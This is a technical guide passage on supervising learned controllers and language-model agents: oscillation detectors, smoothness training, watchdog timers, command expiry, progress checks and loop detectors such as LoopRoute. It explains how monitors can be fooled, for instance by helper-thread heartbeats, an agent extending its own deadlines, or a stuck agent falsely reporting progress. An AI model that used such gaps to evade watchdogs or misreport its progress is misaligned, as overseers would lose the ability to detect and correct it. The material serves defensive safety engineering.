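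The swinging wears the valve even when temperatures stay harmless. At ±15 points and 120 seconds, the valve reverses 1,440 times a day and travels the equivalent of 432 full strokes from closed to open. A valve rated for a million reversals would last less than two years at that rate, and less than four months under the agent that alternates between 45% and 55%. Hägglund (1992), in *Disturbance Supervision in Feedback Loops*, writes that oscillating control signals also often raise energy consumption, and that in a factory the swings tend to spread to neighbouring loops. A daily count of reversals, including the small ones, can alert maintenance staff to these problems without taking control away from the agent.

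### Integrating the error between zero crossings

Hägglund designed a detector that plant operators could attach to almost any loop without tuning it. It works on the control error, the difference between the measured quantity and its target. Each time the error changes sign, the detector looks at the integral of its absolute size since the previous sign change:

IAE = ∫ |error| dt, from one zero crossing to the next.

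Under good control the error is small and changes sign often, so the IAE stays small. A disturbance makes the error larger and longer-lasting. If the IAE exceeds a limit, the detector registers one disturbance. If it registers many in a limited time, it reports an oscillation.

The limit follows from the smallest oscillation worth detecting. Half a cycle of a sine wave with amplitude a and angular frequency ω has an IAE of 2a/ω. Hägglund sets the limit to this value at the loop's *ultimate frequency*, where the total lag reaches 180 degrees. The counter works at every sample as follows:

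x = γx + 1 if the detector has just registered a disturbance, otherwise x = γx.

The factor γ is slightly below 1, so old disturbances gradually lose weight. It equals 1 − h/T, where h is the time between samples and T is the supervision time, which Hägglund sets to 50 ultimate periods. The alarm sounds when x exceeds 10.

For the valve with a total delay of 20 seconds, the ultimate period is 80 seconds. If swings of ±0.1 °C are acceptable, the IAE limit is 2 × 0.1 × 80/(2π), or about 2.5 °C·s. Each half-cycle of the ±0.45 °C swing has an IAE of 18 °C·s, far above the limit. With the standard settings, x passes 10 after eleven half-cycles, or eleven minutes. Lowering the count threshold from 10 to 3, and the supervision time in proportion, shortens this to about four minutes.

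The method does not require the swings to have a particular shape. Noise has little effect on it, because extra sign changes near zero remove only a small part of the integral. It does not detect cycles longer than ten ultimate periods (about 13 minutes here), because their half-cycles are too infrequent to keep x high.

The detector assumes an average error of zero, which is its main weakness for learned controllers. If an agent holds the room 0.5 °C too warm on average while the temperature swings by ±0.45 °C, the error never changes sign and the detector misses the oscillation. In *Industrial Applications of Automatic Performance Monitoring Tools*, Hägglund suggests measuring deviations from a slowly updated average instead.

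The same paper reports results from paper mills. In one, valve friction was making a loop that diluted pulp with water oscillate by a few percent, and the detector raised an alarm after about three minutes. Operators had overlooked the problem for a long time because their displays showed only a coarse bar. Another mill ran the method on over 91% of the control loops in its carton board plant and listed the ten worst for its maintenance staff. One commercial controller that used the method also stopped adapting its settings as soon as it detected an oscillation, which is a sensible rule for any agent that keeps learning during operation.

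### Autocorrelation and spectra

*Autocorrelation* measures how closely a signal resembles a delayed copy of itself. For samples x₁ to x_N with mean m, the autocorrelation at a delay of k samples is

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ (xₜ − m)².

The autocorrelation of a regular oscillation is clearly negative at a delay of half the period and high at a delay of one full period, while that of random noise stays near zero at both. The designer chooses the window length, the range of delays to search and how high a peak must be to count as oscillation.

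With one sample every 10 seconds, the 120-second valve swing produces a peak at k = 12. A six-minute window holds 36 samples but only 24 pairs spaced 12 samples apart, so this formula gives a peak of only about 0.67 even for a perfect oscillation. Longer windows bring the peak closer to 1 but delay detection.

Autocorrelation can find a regular swing in noise that would make a reversal counter miscount. It misses swings whose period keeps changing, such as the growing one above, and responds as strongly to harmless regular disturbances as to harmful ones. It also doesn't measure size, so a ripple of ±0.1 points scores as high as a swing of ±15, and the detector needs a minimum amplitude as well. *Performance indices*, from the manual for a commercial loop monitor, describes an index from −1 to 1, where a value above 0.5 indicates a fairly regular oscillation. The monitor reports amplitude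 and severity separately.

A *spectral* detector splits the signal into sine waves with a Fourier transform, then adds up the energy in the band where the loop might oscillate. It trips if this energy exceeds both a fixed amount and a fixed share of the total. About 99% of a triangular wave's energy lies at its main frequency, so the valve swing stands out once the window covers a few cycles, which takes about six minutes here. The detector can easily miss short bursts because the rest of the window dilutes them. A single large correction can cause a false trip because a sudden jump contains energy at many frequencies.

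A detector that samples too slowly can report a real oscillation at the wrong frequency. With one sample every 10 seconds, for example, a temperature swing with a 12-second period looks exactly like one with a 60-second period.

It may seem natural to look for the tallest peak in the spectrum. Mysore and colleagues found this to be a poor measure for neural networks, whose commands often have no distinct peak but considerable amplitude across many frequencies. Suppose one controller's commands contain a single component of 3 points, and another's contain 20 components of 1 point each at similar frequencies. The first has the taller peak, but the amplitudes of the second add up to almost seven times as much. Mysore and colleagues therefore defined a smoothness score that uses every component:

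Sm = 2/(n × fₛ) × Σ Mᵢfᵢ.

Here Mᵢ is the amplitude at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of components and fₛ is the sampling rate. Lower scores mean smoother commands, but scores for different tasks are not comparable.

### ROVER, a detector from aviation

Pilot-induced oscillations can become dangerous within seconds, so a detector for them can't wait for ten half-cycles. ROVER, short for Real-Time Oscillation Verifier, makes up for having little data by requiring several kinds of evidence at once. Suliman, Yilmaz and Pavel, in *Harmonizing Real-Time Oscillation Verifier (ROVER) with Handling Qualities Assessment*, describe how it works:

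1. Filter the pilot's stick movements and the aircraft's rate of rotation to remove fast noise.
2. Find the peaks in both signals, ignoring any that are too small or too close to the last one.
3. Calculate the amplitude of each signal, the frequency of the aircraft's motion, and how far the motion lags the stick.
4. Give one point for each value that meets its threshold.

For a simulated helicopter in a rolling task, the thresholds were a stick amplitude of 2.5 degrees, a roll rate of 18 degrees per second, a frequency between 1 and 8 radians per second and a lag of 75 degrees. A score of four means a fully developed oscillation, and two consecutive scores of three trigger a warning.

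The lag condition matters because pilots often move the stick back and forth in normal flight. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the aircraft's angle lags the stick by about 180 degrees, so the two move in roughly opposite directions. ROVER uses the rate of rotation, which leads the angle by 90 degrees, so it checks for a lag near 90 degrees. The rate also shows the onset of an oscillation more clearly than the angle does.

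ROVER needs only a few peaks, so it can respond within about one cycle, but it produces many false alarms. Suliman and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it detected 91% of the oscillations that pilots reported, but agreed with the pilots in only 34% of the cases where they noticed no oscillation. The thresholds also depended on the task, the helicopter and its configuration.

*Suppression of Pilot-Induced Oscillation (PIO)* (Johnson, 2002) reports flight tests in a modified F-16. When the detector, ROVER, found an oscillation, it switched on a filter that weakened the pilot's commands at the oscillating frequencies. The filter was key to suppressing oscillations. With the original thresholds, ROVER matched the pilots' observations 72% of the time, and most errors were false detections. Adjusting the thresholds afterwards raised agreement to at most 82%. Because they were tuned on recorded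 flights, agreement might well be lower on new ones.

If a detector wrongly trips in 1% of six-minute windows, it takes control from a healthy agent more than twice a day, so an agent that runs all day needs a much lower rate of false trips. Engineers should set the thresholds from logs of normal operation and check them on logs they did not use for tuning.

### Agent, disturbance or daily cycle

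A correct agent also swings its commands when the heat load swings. The valve equation can separate the two cases. The detector can estimate the outside heat from

outside effect = measured rate of temperature change + 0.002 × (v − 50).

If the valve alone causes the swing, the two terms cancel and the estimate stays near zero. If a machine next door switches on and off, the estimate rises and falls with it. The calculation needs a reasonably accurate model and must account for the thermometer's delay. In a computing system, engineers can often measure the load directly, for example as requests per second.

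An estimate near zero rules out the surroundings as the source of the oscillation, but the agent may not be the cause either, since a sticking valve or a slew limit can also sustain one. To check for friction, Hägglund recommends making small manual changes to the command and seeing whether the measurement follows. Engineers often mistake friction for bad tuning and make the controller slower, which doesn't remove the friction.

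The most direct test is to stop the feedback. If the swing continues while the valve is held still, it must come from outside the loop. A trip to a constant fallback provides this evidence automatically. According to Thornhill and Hägglund, patterns in routine data can suggest a cause, but a full diagnosis typically requires taking the loop out of normal operation. *Loop Performance Diagnostics*, from a control-system manual, also advises checking whether the target oscillates, which happens only if another controller sets it. This check applies directly to a learned model that adjusts the targets of a conventional controller.

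Sometimes the agent and an external disturbance both contribute to an oscillation. Hägglund shows that a controller cancels slow disturbances and the process smooths out fast ones, but feedback can amplify those in between. Without a slew limit, the agent that opens the valve 35 points per degree makes the effect of a 90-second swing in heat load almost six times as large as it would be with the valve held still. A less aggressive fallback would help here, even though the disturbance is external. If the agent is reducing the swing, however, a trip makes the swing worse, so the detector should only raise an alarm.

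Daily cycles are easier to recognise. A valve that follows the outdoor temperature reverses about twice a day, far too rarely to be mistaken for oscillation in a six-minute window. A false alarm is more likely with autocorrelation over several days of data, which would give the daily cycle a very high score. The search should therefore exclude delays longer than the period of the slowest oscillation the loop can produce.

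### Training smoother agents

Engineers can also make oscillation less likely before deployment. The starting point for much of this work is CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2020. It subtracts two penalties from the quantity that training maximises:

objective = expected reward − λ_T × |π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)| − λ_S × |π(sₜ) − π(s̄)|.

Here π(s) is the action the network outputs in state s, and λ_T and λ_S are the weights on the temporal and spatial penalties. The temporal penalty discourages different actions in successive states, and the spatial penalty does the same for similar states. The state s̄ is the current state with a little random noise added.

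The table shows results from flights of a real quadrotor drone. PID is a conventional controller, and Neuroflight is an earlier learned controller whose designers tried to use the reward to make flight smooth.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (A) | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
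| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used far less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. The team considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. CAPS also used simpler rewards than Neuroflight, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

Filtering a trained network's output is not a reliable way to stop oscillation. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a network trained for a simple tracking task. Some caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control, probably because the network had been trained without a filter.

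A fixed penalty can also suppress changes that the task requires. Cao, Lee and colleagues adapted CAPS to camera images in *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023). In simulation, this raised the share of completed runs from 59% to 87%, but the car sometimes lost control because it did not brake and steer sharply enough in tight curves. Relaxing the penalty whenever speed or reward was low raised the completion rate to 95%.

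CAPS treats the valve sequences 50, 55, 60, 65 and 50, 55, 50, 55 alike, because every step is 5 points. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Grad-CAPS, which instead penalises the difference between one step and the next. This difference is 0 for the steady movement and 10 for the zigzag. Grad-CAPS also divides by the net movement, so that the network can't lower the penalty simply by moving less. When agents had to follow a square wave, those trained with CAPS earned an average reward of −18.6, while those trained with Grad-CAPS matched the unpenalised agent's −14.3.

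### The 2026 comparisons

In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) present CATS, a method that drops the spatial penalty and keeps only the temporal one. CATS raises the temporal penalty's weight steadily from zero during training, so the agent can first learn what earns reward. The paper proves that this penalty also has a spatial effect. If two states can lead to the same next state, pulling both their actions towards the action in that next state also pulls those two actions towards each other.

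Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63.2% on average. On the three walking and hopping tasks, it was the only one of six smoothing methods that never reduced the average reward.

Many algorithms train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to predict the total reward that each action will lead to. If the critic rates two very different actions almost equally, a tiny change in the state can change which one it rates higher, and the actor learns to switch too. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) introduced PAVE, which smooths the critic instead of the actor. The later *POISE* (2026) penalises changes in the critic's highest-rated action, weighted by how much predicted reward the agent would lose by keeping the old one.

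On six simulated tasks with the algorithm TD3, POISE improved the smoothness score 5.9-fold on average, compared with 2.2-fold for PAVE. CAPS made control slightly less smooth on one task, and Kwak and Hwang's method did so on two. POISE's reward rose by 14% on one task and fell by 11% on another. With a second algorithm, SAC, POISE improved smoothness 2.3-fold on average. Neither study compares POISE with CATS, so it's unclear which is better. *DAMPER* (2026) adjusts the smoothing during training according to whether it conflicts with the reward.

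### Why a smooth agent still needs a detector

A good smoothness score doesn't guarantee good control. Ahn and colleagues had a real robot arm reach for 36 targets and hold its position there for one second:

| Training | Within 10 cm | Within 5 cm | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.3% | 2.8% | 6.104 |
| CAPS | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.081 |
| CATS | 72.2% | 16.7% | 0.105 |

CAPS produced the smoothest movements but never held the arm within 5 cm of a target.

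Smoothness also depends on sensor noise. In the simulated hopping task with SAC, CATS scored 0.259 with clean sensor readings and 1.429 with the strongest noise tested, almost as rough as the unpenalised agent's 1.507 with clean readings. A sensor that becomes noisy after deployment can therefore undo most of the improvement.

The score gives slow swings little weight because it multiplies amplitude by frequency. Alternating between 45% and 55% scores roughly twice as badly as the slow ±15-point swing, even though the slow swing moves the temperature nine times as far.

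Oscillation is a property of the whole loop, so a smooth policy can still oscillate. The agent that opens the valve 35 points per degree responds in proportion to temperature, with no jumps for a smoothness penalty to remove, yet its swings grew once a slew limit added lag. Training for smoothness can still make detection faster. If an agent rarely reverses direction in normal operation, three reversals may be enough to trigger a trip, which saves a minute in the valve example.

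## Detecting a stalled or late agent

Oscillation detectors count movements, so they can't detect a valve that has stopped moving. Detecting a stalled agent requires other checks. If the agent sends nothing, a timer is enough. If its actions arrive but are based on old measurements, the watchdog has to check the measurements' age. If its actions arrive on time and use current measurements but achieve nothing, the watchdog has to measure progress.

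### The watchdog timer

A *watchdog timer* is a countdown that the agent has to keep restarting. For the cooling valve, it could work like this:

1. The timer starts at 30 seconds and counts down on its own clock.
2. Each valid command from the agent sets it back to 30. Engineers call this restart a kick, or a *heartbeat* when it is a regular signal sent over a network.
3. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog trips, connects the fallback and logs the event.

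On many small computers, the timer only restarts the processor. That is not enough for the valve, which would stay in its last position during the restart.

The timer should run on separate hardware. Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* describes how the Clementine spacecraft lost nearly all its fuel in May 1994, after two months of mapping the moon. Its processor hung, probably because of a software crash, and left one or more thrusters firing. Controllers on Earth sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset finally worked, but too little fuel remained for a planned visit to an asteroid. The designers had written a timeout to stop runaway thrusters, but it ran in software and hung too. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, which the project left unused over the objections of the lead software designer.

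Ganssle adds that the watchdog needs its own clock and settings that the monitored software cannot change. In another of Ganssle's examples, the software in a gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays crashed, and the watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter. But the crashed program kept running and reopened the shutter while an executive's head was in the path of the beam. A single signal from a faulty agent should therefore never be enough to cancel a trip.

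Spacecraft often carry a *command-loss timer* as well, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it runs out, the onboard computer treats the radio link as faulty and may switch to a backup receiver or put the spacecraft into a safe state. Because the timer is at the receiving end, it can detect a failure anywhere between the ground station and the spacecraft. For the same reason, the watchdog for an agent in a distant data centre belongs next to the valve the agent controls.

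### Calculating the timeout

The car-industry standard ISO 26262 calls the available time the *fault tolerant time interval*. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The system has to both detect the fault and reach a safe state within this interval, according to Texas Instruments' safety documentation for its microcontrollers (2023).

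Suppose the agent opens the valve to 60% and then freezes while the temperature is on target. As in the earlier example, the temperature then takes 100 seconds to reach the 2 °C limit. Three delays have to come out of those 100 seconds:

- The watchdog checks the timer once a second, so it may trip up to 1 second late.
- Switching to the fallback takes 2 seconds.
- The fallback returns the valve to 50% at 0.5 points per second, which takes 20 seconds. The valve's error shrinks steadily during the return, so the temperature drifts only half as far as with a frozen valve. The return therefore counts as 10 seconds.

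longest timeout = 100 − 1 − 2 − 10 = 87 seconds.

Less favourable starting states leave much less time:

| Valve frozen at | Temperature at that moment | Time to the limit | Longest timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | On target | 100 s | 87 s |
| 60% | 0.5 °C too cold | 75 s | 62 s |
| 70% | On target | 50 s | 27 s |
| 70% | 0.5 °C too cold | 37.5 s | 14.5 s |

The timeout also has to be longer than any gap between commands in normal operation. If the agent starts an inference every 10 seconds and each takes between 3 and 8 seconds, two good commands can arrive up to 15 seconds apart. A timeout of 14.5 seconds would cause false trips. The designer could limit the valve to between 40% and 60%, which would rule out the last two rows and allow a timeout between 15 and 62 seconds. A timeout of 30 seconds is within that range and tolerates one lost command, which can stretch the gap to 25 seconds.

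Making the timeout much longer than necessary has no benefit. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (Koopman, 2014) recommends the shortest practical timeout and gives the example of a task that must run every 5 milliseconds. If that task stalls, an 800-millisecond watchdog doesn't trigger until the task is 795 milliseconds late.

All these figures assume a steady heat load. If the valve freezes at 50% just as a jump in load moves the balance point to 80%, the room reaches the limit in 33 seconds. A fallback fixed at 50% would not help. A fallback that opens the valve to 80% at 0.5 points per second would let the room warm by 1.8 °C during the movement alone. That leaves almost no time for detection, so the fallback has to move the valve faster.

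The valve has a clear limit of 2 °C, but the start of a hazardous event is harder to define for a car. Jones and colleagues replace subjective judgement with a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. They measure the time from a deliberately caused fault until the score passes a threshold, and use the shortest time measured for each hazard as its interval.

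### Signals that arrive too early

A simple watchdog timer accepts a restart signal at any time, so a program stuck in a tight loop may keep restarting the timer. A *windowed watchdog* also rejects signals that arrive too early. Analog Devices' *The Basics of Windowed Watchdogs* (2021) describes a cycle with a closed window followed by an open window. A signal during the closed window counts as a fault, while one during the open window starts a new cycle. If the open window ends without a signal, that is also a fault. Ganssle argues that a crashed program will probably run too fast or too slowly, and is unlikely to hit the open window by accident.

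Good valve commands arrive between 5 and 15 seconds apart, so the window could be closed for the first 4 seconds and then open until 30 seconds. An early command would suggest that the model hasn't run. For example, the surrounding software may be catching an error and immediately sending a stored answer.

The chips that Analog Devices describes have other options that would suit a learned controller. After a restart, the first window has no closed part and can last longer, which gives a large model time to load. The chip can also wait for a second fault before it reacts, in which case two valid signals in a row clear the first fault. Some chips use a *challenge-response* scheme, in which the processor must read a number from the watchdog and return the correct result of a calculation. A similar test for a learned controller would periodically run a stored observation through the model and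 compare the output with the known answer.

### Heartbeats that hide a dead controller

Programs often run several *threads*, which are sequences of instructions that proceed side by side. If a small helper thread or a hardware timer sends the heartbeats, they arrive on time however long the main work takes, but they also keep arriving after the main work has stopped. *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers* (Koopman, 2010) gives the example of a 250-millisecond watchdog that a timer routine restarts every 200 milliseconds, so the application can hang completely without causing a trip.

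EmbeddedRelated's *Watchdog Timer Anti-patterns* points out that a helper can still send the signal if it does so only when it has evidence that the main work is running. Koopman's rule is that every periodic task must contribute to that evidence. The valve's sensor reader, model and limiter would each set a flag after finishing their part of a cycle. The helper would restart the timer only when all three flags are set, and then clear them.

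AUTOSAR, a software standard for cars, specifies a watchdog manager that monitors checkpoints programmers place in the code. The manager checks whether each periodic task reaches its checkpoints often enough but not too often, whether the time between checkpoints is acceptable, and whether the task reaches them in a permitted order. The order check would detect a valve command that the software sent without running the model.

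Requiring proof of work delays crash detection when the work takes an unpredictable time, because the timeout must allow for the slowest case. Kafka passes streams of messages between programs, and a program that reads from it keeps its share of the messages as long as it sends heartbeats. *KIP-62*, a design proposal that Apache Kafka adopted, explains that heartbeats and message processing originally shared one thread, so a program that hung also stopped sending heartbeats. But a program that sometimes needed 10 minutes to process a batch also needed a 10-minute timeout, so Kafka took 10 minutes to detect a crash.

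The proposal moved the heartbeats to a background thread and added a second timer for the work itself. Its suggested defaults were 10 seconds without a heartbeat and 5 minutes without a new request for messages. When the second timer runs out, the background thread stops its heartbeats and gives up the program's share of the messages. Conduktor's *Consumer poll and heartbeat settings* lists a heartbeat timeout of 45 seconds since version 3.0. Separate timers also suit a language-model agent, whose process should respond within seconds even though a single answer may take minutes.

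### Late and outdated actions

A command can arrive on schedule and still be out of date. Suppose requests have piled up in a queue, so every valve command is based on a temperature reading from 60 seconds earlier. The commands still arrive every 10 seconds and restart the timer. The room is 0.5 °C too warm, so the agent opens the valve to 60%. The room reaches its target after 25 seconds, but the agent's commands don't reflect this for another 60 seconds, and by then the room is 1.2 °C too cold.

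To detect this, each command has to carry the time of the measurement it was computed from rather than the time it was sent, because an agent can send a new command based on an old reading. The command also needs an *expiry time*, after which the system may no longer use it. For the valve, this could be 35 seconds after the measurement, which allows for the slowest inference and one lost command.

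A separate *acting loop* enforces the expiry times. It must never call the model and wait for an answer, or it will hang whenever the model does. Once a second, it does the following:

1. Take the newest command that has arrived, and discard any older ones.
2. Discard the new command as well if it has expired.
3. If a valid new command remains, pass it to the limiter.
4. Otherwise keep the valve where it is until the command in force expires, then switch to the fallback.

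In the queue example, every new command has already expired when it arrives, so the loop switches to the fallback as soon as the last valid command expires. The loop also detects an agent that sends nothing. But the loop can hang too, so a hardware timer should monitor it.

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) uses this arrangement for learned agents that manage cloud servers. It runs the model separately from the acting loop, which acts when a new prediction arrives or a maximum wait has passed, whichever comes first. If there is no unexpired prediction by then, the agent should take a conservative action. Developers can also supply a simple rule to use when the model is inaccurate. The rule's outputs expire too, because they also depend on recent measurements.

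How long the loop should wait for a prediction depends on the harm a late one can do. One agent decides once a second whether to run processors above their normal speed. A few seconds at the wrong speed only waste power, so the loop waits up to 5 seconds before returning the processors to normal. Another agent lends idle processor cores to other programs and has to return them before their owners need them. It predicts demand 25 milliseconds ahead, and the loop waits at most 100 milliseconds.

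Expiry times are unreliable when the sensor's and watchdog's clocks disagree. If the sensor's clock runs a minute ahead of the watchdog's, a minute-old reading looks new. The watchdog can avoid this by numbering each reading before passing it to the agent and recording the time on its own clock. The agent returns the number with its command, and the watchdog looks up when it issued that number.

### Measuring progress

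Timers and expiry times don't help if the agent keeps responding but makes no progress. A bug report in Apache Kafka's issue tracker describes a program that very occasionally got into this state. It kept requesting messages and sending heartbeats at the normal rate, but every request came back empty while unread messages piled up. Only a restart fixed it. The clearest sign was that the program's recorded position in the stream had stopped moving.

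A *progress measure* is a quantity that changes as the work advances. A progress check trips if the measure changes by less than a minimum amount within a set time. The watchdog should get the measure from the controlled system, not the agent, because a stuck agent may still report that everything is going well.

Nav2, a widely used software package for robot navigation, has a simple progress check in *simple_progress_checker.cpp*. The checker stores the robot's position and the time, and updates both once the robot is more than 0.5 m from the stored position. If the robot takes longer than 10 seconds to move that far, the check fails. A robot that turns on the spot would fail this check, so Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker* also counts a rotation of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, as progress.

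Both versions measure movement rather than progress toward the goal, so a robot that drives back and forth over one metre passes the check indefinitely. Measuring the straight-line distance to the goal would catch this, but it would cause false trips whenever the robot had to drive around a wall. A better measure is the remaining length of the planned path. The check could require this length to reach a new minimum every 30 seconds, and reset when a blocked corridor forces a new plan.

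### Loop detectors for language-model agents

Progress is harder to measure for a language-model agent, because many tasks have no equivalent of distance. Software for these agents therefore usually looks for repetition. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, part of a toolkit for building such agents, is on by default and can stop a run when it finds one of these patterns:

- the same action with the same result four times
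- the same action with an error three times
- three messages in a row from the agent without user input or progress
- two action-result pairs that alternate for six cycles
- repeated errors because the conversation has become too long for the model.

What such a detector catches depends largely on how it defines "the same". OpenHands ignores identifiers and performance figures but compares the thought that accompanies each action, so it could miss a repeated command if the agent words its reasoning differently each time. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* compares only the inputs of a call, so it misses loops in which an input such as a timestamp changes every time, unless the developer specifies which inputs matter. *loop_detector*, a module for the Rust programming language, covers part of this gap by also comparing results. It reports a lack of progress when an agent calls the same tool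 at least five times with different inputs and gets identical results.

OpenRouter's detector is off by default. With the recommended settings, it records the second repeat of a call, blocks the third and ends the run at the sixth. Five identical calls made at once count as one, because the model hasn't yet received a result that could change its next call. OpenRouter advises against blocking calls without a final stop, since the model could keep retrying the blocked call. The detector can also use a stronger model for the next turn and then switch back.

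### LoopRoute

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, tested this kind of temporary handover in detail. Their method, LoopRoute, combines a large language model with Jev, a fast and cheap model that scores a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. Jev is in charge by default. The handover works as follows:

1. The software turns the observed situation into a *state key*, a short code that is identical whenever the situation is. It covers facts such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. It leaves out the step number and the history, which change even when the agent is going round in circles.
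2. Jev proposes an action. The software looks up how often the agent has already carried out that action under that key.
3. If the count is below two, the action goes ahead.
4. If the count is two or more, the software discards the proposal before it takes effect. The language model then chooses the next two actions, with the result of the first available before it chooses the second.
5. Jev takes over again, without any test of whether the problem is solved. A later loop triggers another handover.

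In one household task, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. When Jev proposed examining the microwave for the third time in the same state, LoopRoute intercepted the proposal. The language model opened the microwave and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. Without help, Jev had not finished by the 100-step limit.

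Yu and colleagues used three text-based benchmarks: 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 100 navigation and retrieval tasks in MapReader, and 100 cooking games in TextWorld. They also tested two controls that break loops without a language model. *Rank* replaces a repeated action with Jev's next-best option, and *Requery* removes the repeated action from the list and runs Jev again. The table shows success rates, and the last two rows are averages over seven language models.

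| Controller | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev with Rank | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with Requery | 82.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with LoopRoute | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Language model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

On the first two benchmarks, LoopRoute did almost as well as the language model alone and reduced the average cost by 71% and 31%. The controls show that preventing repetition is not enough, because an agent can avoid repeating itself and still make no progress. On MapReader, Rank cut actions repeated beyond the threshold from 5,462 to 42, while LoopRoute with one of the language models still had 282. Yet Rank solved 62 tasks and LoopRoute solved 97.

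The timing of the help also seems to matter. In a separate comparison, the language model took over at random moments for about as many total actions as with LoopRoute. Success on MapReader was 74%, against 99% with LoopRoute, and success on cooking was 75%, against 86%. The random takeovers lasted one action instead of up to two, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Adding a second trigger, which fired when Jev reported low confidence, raised language-model requests on ALFWorld from 230 to 399 without increasing the total number of tasks solved.

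In the published counts, Jev working alone repeated an action beyond the threshold in 135 of the 137 tasks it failed and in 24 of the 197 it completed. The condition therefore missed only two failures, but it would have interrupted about one in eight successful runs. The tasks are text games whose state the software can read exactly, and a state key would be harder to define for a web browser or a large software project. Yu and colleagues had also used some of the tasks during development.

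The same rule worked with five other fast models, although they sometimes relied mostly on the language model. One of them, Laya, solved no MapReader tasks alone and 88% with LoopRoute, but this took 1,763 language-model requests, slightly more than the 1,740 the language model needed to do all the tasks by itself.

### Why cooking was harder

In the cooking games, one wrong action can destroy an ingredient that the recipe needs. A loop detector can't prevent this, because it responds only after an action has been executed at least twice. Two of the language models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each completed all 100 games when they made every decision, but only 83 with LoopRoute. In all 17 of each model's failures, the game ended after an irreversible action by Jev.

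Getting an agent out of a loop can expose it to more irreversible mistakes. Jev alone lost 3 games through irreversible actions and ran out of steps in 43. With LoopRoute and the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it lost 11 games through irreversible actions and ran out of steps in only 2, probably because games that used to stall now continued long enough for Jev to make such a mistake. Before adding automatic recovery, engineers should therefore make sure that the agent's irreversible actions need approval or can be undone for a while.

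### Waiting and repeating on purpose

An agent is sometimes right to do nothing or repeat its last action. When the room is on target and the heat load is steady, for example, the agent should send "50%" at every action, all day. A progress check on the valve should therefore apply only while there is something to correct, such as a temperature more than 0.5 °C from its target. It must also allow time for the correction. With the valve 5 points from balance, the temperature changes by 0.3 °C in 30 seconds, so a check that requires a change of 0.2 °C in that time leaves some room for a slow thermometer.

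Language-model agents often have to check repeatedly whether a long job has finished. OpenRouter lets developers exempt a tool from the count, and PraisonAI recommends raising the thresholds of its *doom loop detection* or turning it off for this pattern. But with a complete exemption, an agent can wait forever for a job that has crashed. It is safer to compare results as well as calls, so that a check that returns 50% complete after one that returned 40% does not count as a repetition. Better still, the harness can wait and run the model again only when the job finishes or a deadline passes.

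Other slow operations, such as installing new firmware, give no sign of progress. EmbeddedRelated lists turning off the watchdog during such operations as a bad practice. The designer can instead give each kind of operation its own maximum duration, which the watchdog applies when the operation starts. The agent should not be able to set or extend that duration, or it could postpone a watchdog trip indefinitely by announcing one wait after another. A robot waiting for a lift could get 60 seconds instead of Nav2's usual 10, provided a signal from the lift confirms that the lift is on its way.

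Some false trips will remain, so the first response should disrupt the run only slightly. LoopRoute interrupts one successful run in eight, which is tolerable because each interruption lasts only two actions. The number of interruptions per run should also be limited. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, seven ALFWorld tasks failed even after 8 to 13 handovers each. It would make more sense to stop the agent and call a person after the third or fourth handover.

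## Catching slow errors that stay within the limits

A small error in one direction can do harm without a large step, a reversal or a missed command. Suppose the cooling valve should be at 50% but the agent holds it at 52%. The room cools by 2 × 0.002 = 0.004 °C per second and reaches the 2 °C limit after 500 seconds. In that time the agent sends about 50 commands, all on time, and the valve moves once, by 2 points. If the agent instead opens the valve by another 0.2 points at every action, the room reaches the limit sooner, in just over five minutes, with the valve still below 57%.

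### Operating ranges and movement budgets

The simplest remedy is an absolute operating range for the temperature. A valve range of 40% to 60% would miss both errors, because they stay inside it. If the watchdog trips when the temperature is 1.5 °C from target, it catches the 2-point error after 375 seconds and leaves 0.5 °C for the fallback. But it also trips on some healthy agents, such as the one with a 6-point step limit that let the room warm by 1.8 °C after a jump in heat load.

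A *movement budget* limits the total change over a longer window. If the valve may move at most 5 points from where it was ten minutes ago, the creeping agent uses up the budget after 250 seconds, when the room is 1.3 °C too cold. The watchdog then has to trip, because blocking further movement would leave the valve at 55% and the room would reach the limit 70 seconds later. The steady 2-point error never uses up this budget, and a budget this tight would also block the response to a new heat load.

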